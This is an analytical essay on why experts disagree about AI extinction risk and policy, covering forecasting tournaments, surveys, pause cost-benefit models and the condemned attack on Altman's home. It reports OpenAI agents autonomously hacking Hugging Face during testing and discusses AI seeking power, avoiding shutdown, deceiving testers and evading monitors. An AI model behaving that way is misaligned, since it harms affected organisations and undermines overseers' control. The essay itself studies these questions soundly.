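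Groups that warn about extinction condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, although one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

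Abrams suggests that increasingly apocalyptic language about AI can still create an urge to act, including violently, especially when governments respond slowly. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone they love may see attacking it as self-defence. Critics can point to Yudkowsky's article, which called for airstrikes on rogue datacenters, but the industry issues such warnings too. Abrams cites Altman, who told a Senate hearing that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

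Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that an argument for lawful, accountable state action does not justify private crime. Private violence would also fail to achieve its aim, because killing one executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals. Even someone certain that advanced AI will kill everyone would have no good reason to think a firebomb would prevent it.

This is a good reply to the claim that the case for a treaty justifies such attacks. Warnings may still contribute to them, since a frightened person may ignore the part about governments and treaties. But the same is true of other serious warnings. The Volcano Group said it wanted to prevent deaths from climate change, and that doesn't mean climate scientists should stop describing the danger.

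The evidence can't establish how much warnings of extinction contribute to attacks. The Altman case has not been tried, the defence blames a mental health crisis, and nobody knows what the accused man would have done if he had never read about extinction. If warnings reached 10 million people and led one of them to attack someone, no survey could detect the effect, but the attack could still kill. Experiments could test whether reading these warnings makes people more willing to excuse violence, though few people who excuse violence ever commit it.

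Given this uncertainty, it would be unreasonable to ask people to hide a forecast they believe, but it is reasonable to ask them to say clearly that private violence is wrong and useless, and to avoid calling AI workers murderers. Neither would weaken their case for a treaty.

### Police monitoring of datacenter opponents

US law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to datacenters as a potential national security threat, according to Abrams. She thinks a purely security-based approach is wrong. She wants police to focus narrowly on signs of violent intent and politicians to respond to legitimate concerns.

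There is a case for some monitoring, because police can't protect a councilman if they ignore threats against him. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report that the attack on Gibson's home came days after he backed a datacenter, and that officials elsewhere have received threats. But they also report that police are arresting residents at public meetings, and most opponents of a datacenter worry about things like noise, water or electricity bills.

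Opposition to datacenters is also a poor sign that someone is dangerous. Suppose 100,000 people actively oppose them and five of those people would attack someone. A screening method that catches four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would give police a list of about 1,000 people, only four of whom would attack anyone. Reading online discussions may not help much. According to PauseAI, Moreno-Gama's messages on its forum contained no explicit call to violence. Specific threats or attempts to get weapons are much better evidence, and police can investigate them without watching everyone who speaks at a planning meeting.

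Abrams suggests that temporary bans on new datacenters, which 14 states were considering in June, might relieve some of the anger. That could help in a place like Martindale-Brightwood, where residents want a say in what a company builds. It would probably not satisfy the Volcano Group, which rejected "offers of participation". A ban adopted soon after a shooting could look like a reward for it. But Gibson's constituents had been making their case peacefully for months beforehand, and rejecting their demands because of the shooting would also let the gunman influence the decision.

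## Why do experts disagree so widely about the danger?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance that AI will cause one at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both estimates as examples of the disagreement. Several research groups have tried to explain it.

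### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters estimated the risks to humanity up to 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

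In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear and biological extinction, so part of the gap probably has nothing to do with AI, though the gap over AI was much larger.

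Some readers blamed the tournament's mix of participants. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. This "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the group's members.

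The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view.

After the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Some of that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

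The medians don't show how much people differed within each group. At the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2 percent, and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 2.4 percent.

Participants in such projects often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part and found that about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together, but the AI groups had no experiment that could settle their question, and many of their agreed tests will not produce an answer until 2030. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the AI collaboration as a study of the method's limits.

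### What could change their minds by 2030?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. They then forecast the answers to the most promising ones. The table shows the median forecasts for six events that could happen by 2030. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 25 percent and 0.1 percent.

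| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it does: concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it does: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
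| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |

The event in the first row explained more of the gap than any other. The median sceptic thought there was only a 1 percent chance that evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed Anthropic's data, would find these abilities, but would become ten times as worried if they did.

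Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change but Yael's would rise to 30.5 percent, widening the gap. If evaluators found nothing, Yael's would fall to 19.4 percent. The pair's combined forecasts make this second outcome more likely, so on average the answer would narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5 percent. The question reduces disagreement mainly because years without such a finding would reassure people like Yael.

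One reason for these small effects is mathematical. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1 percent can't also expect a 20 percent chance of soon believing it is 1 percent, because that would make their average future estimate at least 0.2 percent, twice what they believe now. A confident sceptic must therefore regard almost any alarming evidence as unlikely. The concerned group's estimates had room to change more, but the answer to any single question about the years before 2030 is weak evidence about the 70 years after.

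The event described in the shutdown question may already have happened. The question's definition of power-seeking includes an AI that hacks other systems on its own, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. It is debatable whether OpenAI tried to disable the system itself or only ended a test. If this incident counts, the sceptics' 2023 forecasts imply that their median estimate should rise to only 0.2 percent. Even if AI killed large numbers of people twice, the second time worse than the first, their estimate would rise no higher than 1.3 percent.

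### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer when FRI asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The table gives median forecasts for AI causing at least one of three outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so the columns don't add up to 100.

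| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

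This agreement came from widening the range of harms and lengthening the period, which had different effects. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider range of harms over the same period, it was less than five times as high, although the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then cut the gap to 10 points. The groups therefore disagree much more about whether AI will wipe out humanity this century than about whether it could eventually do terrible harm.

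The thousand-year figures are weak evidence about the future, because most research on forecasting skill covers questions about the next two years, and many participants warned against trusting their own long-range estimates. But the figures do show that most of these sceptics don't think advanced AI is harmless or impossible.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name, while 21 percent said they knew a fair amount about it or knew it well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

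Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief). Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

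That difference depends on a small group. About 26 respondents knew the term, and about four of them agreed with the statement about turning AI off. The sample also included up to ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. Safety researchers know these terms from their work and strongly reject that statement. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, then four of the other 16, or 25 percent, agreed. With so few people, chance could easily explain the remaining difference from 41 percent.

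Self-selection is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about a tenth replied. Of those who replied, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Suppose only half of the people he emailed believed this. If 16 percent of the believers replied and only 5 percent of the others did, about three-quarters of the respondents would still agree. Selection could also create a link between knowledge and worry. Experts who know the safety arguments well and reject them may have little patience for another survey about them, and without their answers, sceptics would look less informed than they are.

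Field acknowledges the selection problem and compares the responses of academics, engineers and safety researchers. The comparison helps to show where their views differ, but it can't show what people in these professions who didn't reply think.

Even a perfect sample would not show whether reading about AI's dangers makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Field tested this more directly by randomly giving participants one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. None had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading may also be too little to change a professional's mind.

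The sceptics in FRI's project read far more than that, and they could explain the concerned group's main arguments much as that group did itself. They still put the risk at 0.12 percent. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor explanation for their views, though it may better explain the views of machine learning engineers who have never looked at the subject.

### Are they arguing about values?

People sometimes disagree about a danger because they want different things. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for such differences in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments conflict.

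The table covers three of the debates. It counts only root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

| What the speakers disagree about | Extinction and similar risks | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Present or past facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values and definitions | 15% | 7% | 40% |

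In the debate about extinction, most disagreements are about causes and predictions. Values account for 11 percent and definitions for about 4 percent. In the debate about relationships, people argue much more over what counts as a genuine human connection and whether AI companionship is worth having. This contrast suggests the method can detect disputes about values when guests have them.

However, Fridman's guests mostly talk about science and technology, and a podcast with more labour organisers or religious leaders might give different results. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted. That is reassuring, but deciding whether two arguments clash over causes or values is harder than extracting them. Koçak and colleagues also study only the reasons people give in public, which may differ from their real ones.

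They cite FRI's project as independent support, since months of discussion there revealed no moral conflict either. But FRI asked participants for probabilities, and people can agree on a probability while caring about very different things. Rosenberg and colleagues also leave open whether motives unrelated to the evidence helped keep the groups from agreeing. The evidence is fairly good that experts disagree about what AI would do, but it doesn't show that they agree about what is worth risking.

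### Can people correct a failure in time?

LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be terrible, and they agree about the current state of the technology. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two disagree largely about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems blocking bad ones much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that society gets no second chance after an existential disaster. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

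The same issue divided the groups in FRI's project. Sceptics expected people to notice dangers early and fix them. The concerned group thought that competition would make companies careless and that making advanced AI act as people intend is a hard, unsolved problem. In Field's survey, respondents rated the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics gave it an average of 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3.

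These sources show that experts disagree about whether people could correct a failure, but none of them measures how much of the gap in risk estimates this disagreement explains. The Hugging Face breach doesn't settle the disagreement. People regained control, as sceptics would expect, but OpenAI had missed or ignored several warnings, as the concerned group would expect. The breach also didn't test what happens when an AI can resist its operators for long, because the agents weren't capable enough.

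### How fast will AI advance?

FRI's two groups disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive this century than about what would follow. In 2023 the sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that businesses would take a long time to adopt new systems.

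The groups also disagreed about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, which the concerned group put at 43 percent and the sceptics at 2 percent. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control powerful AI. Agreeing about the speed of progress would therefore not necessarily bring people closer to agreeing about the danger.

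AI has since progressed faster than some of the forecasts predicted. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. A Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that happened. The guide is a secondary source, so this figure is less certain than the olympiad dates.

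Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but the experts' forecasts were closer. This weakens the sceptics' argument that AI takes longer to develop than experts think. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because a system can win a mathematics medal without having harmful goals or the ability to harm anyone.

FRI regularly surveys a group of experts and superforecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In June 2026 it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. AI meets the survey's definition only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If most panellists do agree before 2100, the median expert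 expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These superforecasters expect such AI slightly earlier than the experts do, so if they are still less worried about extinction, slow timelines can't be the main reason. The comparison with 2022 is loose because the people and questions have changed. The panel also answered before the July breach.

LEAP's figures are easy to misread because panellists are sometimes asked to predict what other panellists will say. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, FRI at first presented one result as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. After criticism, it corrected this to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That is a different claim, since if all the experts were certain that exactly 23 percent would choose that scenario, they would put the chance of a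 majority choosing it at zero.

### Judging something that has never happened

No species has ever built a machine more intelligent than itself, so forecasters have to decide which past events are relevant. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

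Disagreements about each step can multiply into a much larger disagreement about the total risk. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen: people build superintelligent AI, it acquires dangerous goals, it escapes control, it becomes able to kill everyone, and nobody stops it in time. If each has a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is about 0.1 percent. If each has a 75 percent chance, the total is about 24 percent. Those results are close to the two groups' starting estimates.

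Sceptics argued that extinction is unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong, and multiplying their probabilities gives a small number. A member of the concerned group answered that survival needs many things to go right, so the same multiplication would make survival look unlikely. The result depends on how a person divides up the problem. People can also easily multiply wrongly by treating the steps as independent, when an AI intelligent enough to escape control is probably better at the remaining steps too.

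A single percentage can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and possibly stars on the other three. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. In the same way, a sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers may give a low number, while a worried person who counts everything nobody has ruled out may give a high one. They could have the same evidence and differ only in how they treat what is unknown.

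Some evidence suggests that starting assumptions matter, but it comes mostly from participants' explanations of their own forecasts, and nobody has shown experimentally that changing someone's assumptions closes the gap. Still, this explanation fits the tournament's finding that experts were more worried than superforecasters about every extinction risk, including those unrelated to AI.

### Who ends up in each group?

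How participants were chosen certainly affected the best-known numbers. FRI chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the contrast between 20 percent and 0.12 percent does not show how common either view is. Disagreement is also wide in larger samples. Field cites a survey of thousands of machine learning researchers in which roughly 40 percent gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Low response rates also affect surveys like that one, but its organisers did not choose people for their extreme views.

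People also choose whether to enter the field long before a researcher contacts them. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason to become a safety researcher, while someone who finds the idea silly will probably do something else. Safety researchers may therefore know the most about the danger and still be unrepresentative. Superforecasters earn their title by answering questions that typically close within a year or so. This rewards assuming that things will carry on much as before, which is usually right over a few months but may fail when a technology changes quickly.

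People may choose these careers partly because of how worried they already are, but none of the studies followed people over time to see whether the worry came before the job or after it. The studies also didn't measure whether financial interests affected anyone's estimate.

There is better evidence that people trust their own side's experts more. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether leading AI safety researchers would become less worried, while for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. This may be reasonable, since it makes sense to pay attention when someone whose judgment you respect changes their mind. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said the answer would not affect their own estimate at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think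 very differently to me".

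## Why do people who agree about the danger still want different policies?

To choose a policy, people have to combine a forecast of catastrophe with other judgments, such as how well the policy would work and what its downsides would be. The simplest way to do this is a cost-benefit calculation.

Suppose a worldwide pause in AI development would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth, and that each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, or $8,000 trillion in total. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12 percent. On that estimate, the pause would lower the risk by 0.012 percentage points, which is worth about $1 trillion. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20 percent. On that estimate, the pause would lower it by 2 points, which is worth $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

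The sceptic would think a $5 trillion pause absurd, because by their own estimate it would cost five times what it is worth. The worried person would think it cheap. But both would accept a measure that also cut the risk by a tenth and cost $100 billion. Even if it removed only 2 percent of the risk, the sceptic would value it at about $190 billion.

The pause breaks even at a risk of 0.625 percent, so people who put the risk at 1 percent and at 30 percent would both support it. People who put it at 0.5 percent and at 0.7 percent would disagree about it.

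The value placed on a life matters as much as the risk. US regulators often value an American life at more than $10 million. At $10 million, the pause would be worth almost $10 trillion even to the sceptic, so the sceptic should support it. The judge Richard Posner used $50,000 per life when he assessed whether a particle accelerator might destroy the world. At that value, the sceptic should reject even the $100 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk.

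*The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticises Posner's cost-benefit calculation for a particle accelerator as fragile. He put the accelerator's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, a net benefit of $400 million, and the chance of disaster over ten years at one in a million. With extinction priced at $500 trillion, the expected loss is $500 million, so the accelerator is not worth running. The paper suggests that valuing each life at $35,000 would be just as defensible. With nothing else changed, that lowers the expected loss to $350 million and makes the accelerator worth running.

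### One risk, several answers

Suppose everyone agrees that the risk of extinction is 1 percent. If each life is valued at $1 million, a pause that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth $8 trillion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Value of the pause | Worth $5 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8 trillion | Yes |
| The pause cuts the risk by only a twentieth | $4 trillion | No |
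| The pause raises the risk by a tenth | Minus $8 trillion | No |
| 100 billion future people count too | $108 trillion | Yes |
| AI would have saved 4 million lives during the pause | $4 trillion | No |

A pause could raise the risk if it came at the wrong time. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause gives safety researchers time to learn but leaves people exposed to the AI that already exists. A one-month pause at the start of a rapid takeoff lowers the "cumulative hazard", a running total of danger, by 0.117, which would raise a 50 percent chance of getting through safely to about 56 percent. Moving research computing into safety work during that month would raise it to about 65 percent. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good because the existing AI is already dangerous.

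These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and more capable AI might make later safety research more productive. But in this model, two people who are equally afraid could disagree about a pause because one thinks the takeoff has just begun and the other thinks it is nearly over. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes pausing look better by assuming that a year without science carries no risk of a civilisation-ending event. That assumption makes sense if the danger comes from future discoveries, but less sense if existing AI models could cause a catastrophe.

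How much people value future generations affects their view of the pause most when they think the risk is low. If 100 billion future people count as much as people alive today, the pause is worth about $13 trillion even at a risk of 0.12 percent. But someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year would give a life 200 years from now less than a three-hundredth of the weight of a life today. Others think failing to bring people into existence harms nobody.

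The benefits of AI also matter. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk a government that cared only about human welfare would accept in return for much faster economic growth. They find that such a government would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk, and might refuse to develop the most powerful AI if some risk remained. This baseline result can reverse only if well-being can keep rising without limit as people get richer.

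The limit matters because it caps how much people can gain from a gamble. If life today is 90 percent as good as it could ever be, people should accept no more than a 10 percent chance of extinction, even in exchange for a perfect life. If AI could make life 100 times as good as it is now, the same reasoning would justify up to a 99 percent chance of extinction.

Delay does the most harm to people who are already sick or poor. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 5 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 3 million more deaths. If a pause cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would save 8 million lives on average, which is more than the 6 million lost in a two-year pause but less than the 9 million lost in a three-year pause. Faster growth would also help a family living on $3 a day more than a rich one, provided the poor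 family got a share of it. Someone who expects most of the gains to go to shareholders will think that delay harms the poor much less.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that because extinction is permanent, developers should go slowly until the risk is negligible, such as below 0.001 percent per century. Some enthusiasts reply that humanity loses a galaxy it could have settled for every year of delay. The overview answers that humanity would lose the whole cosmos by going extinct. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion.

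This argument would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk. It also leaves out the permanent losses that a delay could cause. People could die waiting for a cure, and a government that gains the power to monitor every large computer may never give it up.

People also draw on different past mistakes when they decide whether acting too early or too late is worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points to early March 2020, when some commentators still dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative. Governments that waited for proof acted too late. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption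 later made online banking possible.

Neither example is decisive, since it is easy to pick a suitable one in hindsight. But courts and officials eventually reversed the encryption rules, so people can sometimes undo a restriction that came too early. This is a much stronger argument for early restrictions that have an end date and that courts can review than for a permanent agency with secret powers.

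### Companies, governments and rival states

People who agree about all these numbers may still disagree about who should have power over AI. The Washington Examiner's *The age of AI is here* gives examples. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, fears powerful companies that sell addictive products and leave people little choice about using them, and he supports a more centralised federal approach. The investor Peter Thiel fears the government more. He has said a government strong enough to stop AI would need "some sort of global totalitarian character".

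Other people worry most that a rival country will build the most powerful AI first, so they may oppose slowing AI down even though they take it very seriously. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries improve their offensive ones.

The table shows the policies that would make sense for someone with each fear. A person may have several of these fears.

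| Greatest fear | View of licensing | View of an international halt |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful companies | Support, if the regulator is independent of the industry | Support, if companies don't write the terms |
| A state with sweeping powers | Oppose, because officials would decide who may build AI | Oppose, because enforcement requires worldwide monitoring |
| A rival state | Accept, if approval is quick and protects secrets | Oppose, unless inspectors can confirm that the rival has stopped |

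People who agree about the risk from AI can still disagree about a halt if they differ in how much they trust the body enforcing it. Suppose two people think a halt would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, but that the enforcing body might become a permanent tyranny, which they consider half as bad as extinction. If one of them puts the chance of tyranny at 3 percent, that person would expect the halt to do more harm than good, because half of 3 is more than 1, while the other, who puts it at 1 percent, would consider the halt worthwhile.

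Distrust also affects which evidence people believe. Someone who distrusts AI companies will not be much reassured by a company's safety report on itself, and may suspect that the company's warnings are a bid for favourable rules. Someone who distrusts intelligence agencies will doubt a secret report about a foreign datacenter.

Some people who distrust regulators would rather leave AI to the courts. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute told the Washington Examiner that when cars made bank robberies easier, the police changed their methods and the government didn't restrict cars. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that regulation tends only to grow, while judges can make the law stricter or looser as they learn. Leaving AI to the courts works reasonably well, but only for harms that leave someone able to sue.

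### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the fullest case against drastic restrictions. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They don't dismiss the larger fears, which Narayanan called "valid things to worry about" in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

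They start by distinguishing between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are costly. A tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise workers. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

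Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives people time to keep control, because they expect companies to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They consider AI that deceives its testers a serious engineering problem that researchers can work on, partly with the help of other AI.

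They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous requests. Governments can fund research, protect whistleblowers and help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software.

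Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to powerful AI would make people less safe. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. If everyone had to rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them could affect thousands of products. Defenders would also lose useful tools that determined attackers could still get by training their own models.

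Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and used Chinese ones instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. This is good evidence that a restriction can hurt defenders, though a rule that gave verified defenders full access would avoid much of the harm.

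In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on access can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. They accept that this delay might help in the short run, and that governments have done too little to build resilience. The second concession weakens their case, because resilience measures can't protect anyone until they are funded.

Their argument is also compatible with a good deal of regulation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the argument doesn't apply to laws against harms AI is causing now, such as deepfakes.

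### What if AI companies adopt AI first?

The AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users when the boldest will set the pace. It cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without formal hospital approval. That figure measures how many doctors use ChatGPT but not how much they rely on it, so it is only a partial answer to the point about working hours.

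The reply is stronger when applied to AI companies, which are skilled at using their own models and face few rules about doing so. If AI speeds up AI research inside these companies, capabilities could advance very quickly while hospitals and factories are still deciding what to buy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this research to become automated gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there may be no sudden jump, but says gradual growth can still become extremely fast.

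It also argues that filters and monitoring are unlikely to control an AI much more capable than the people watching it. An intelligence agency secures its computers, but also has to make sure its employees aren't foreign spies, because no security system can fully protect it from its own staff. Similarly, defensive AI would be little use if it had harmful goals.

The July breach is a problem for one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument. They wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but OpenAI's agents carried out the breach during internal testing, which shows that slow adoption by customers can't prevent every accident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a "turning point" (Toner, 2026). 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* treats incidents of this kind as signs that a global catastrophe could follow, though it acknowledges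 that they did no significant damage.

The two sides agree about many policies. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", since both sides support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Compromise is harder over openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage them because they increase competition and help defenders, and would change their position if the evidence changed. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A government that restricts a model can still allow its release later, so if wrongly allowing release and wrongly restricting it are equally likely and equally harmful at first, restriction is safer.

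### Limits that no sum overrides

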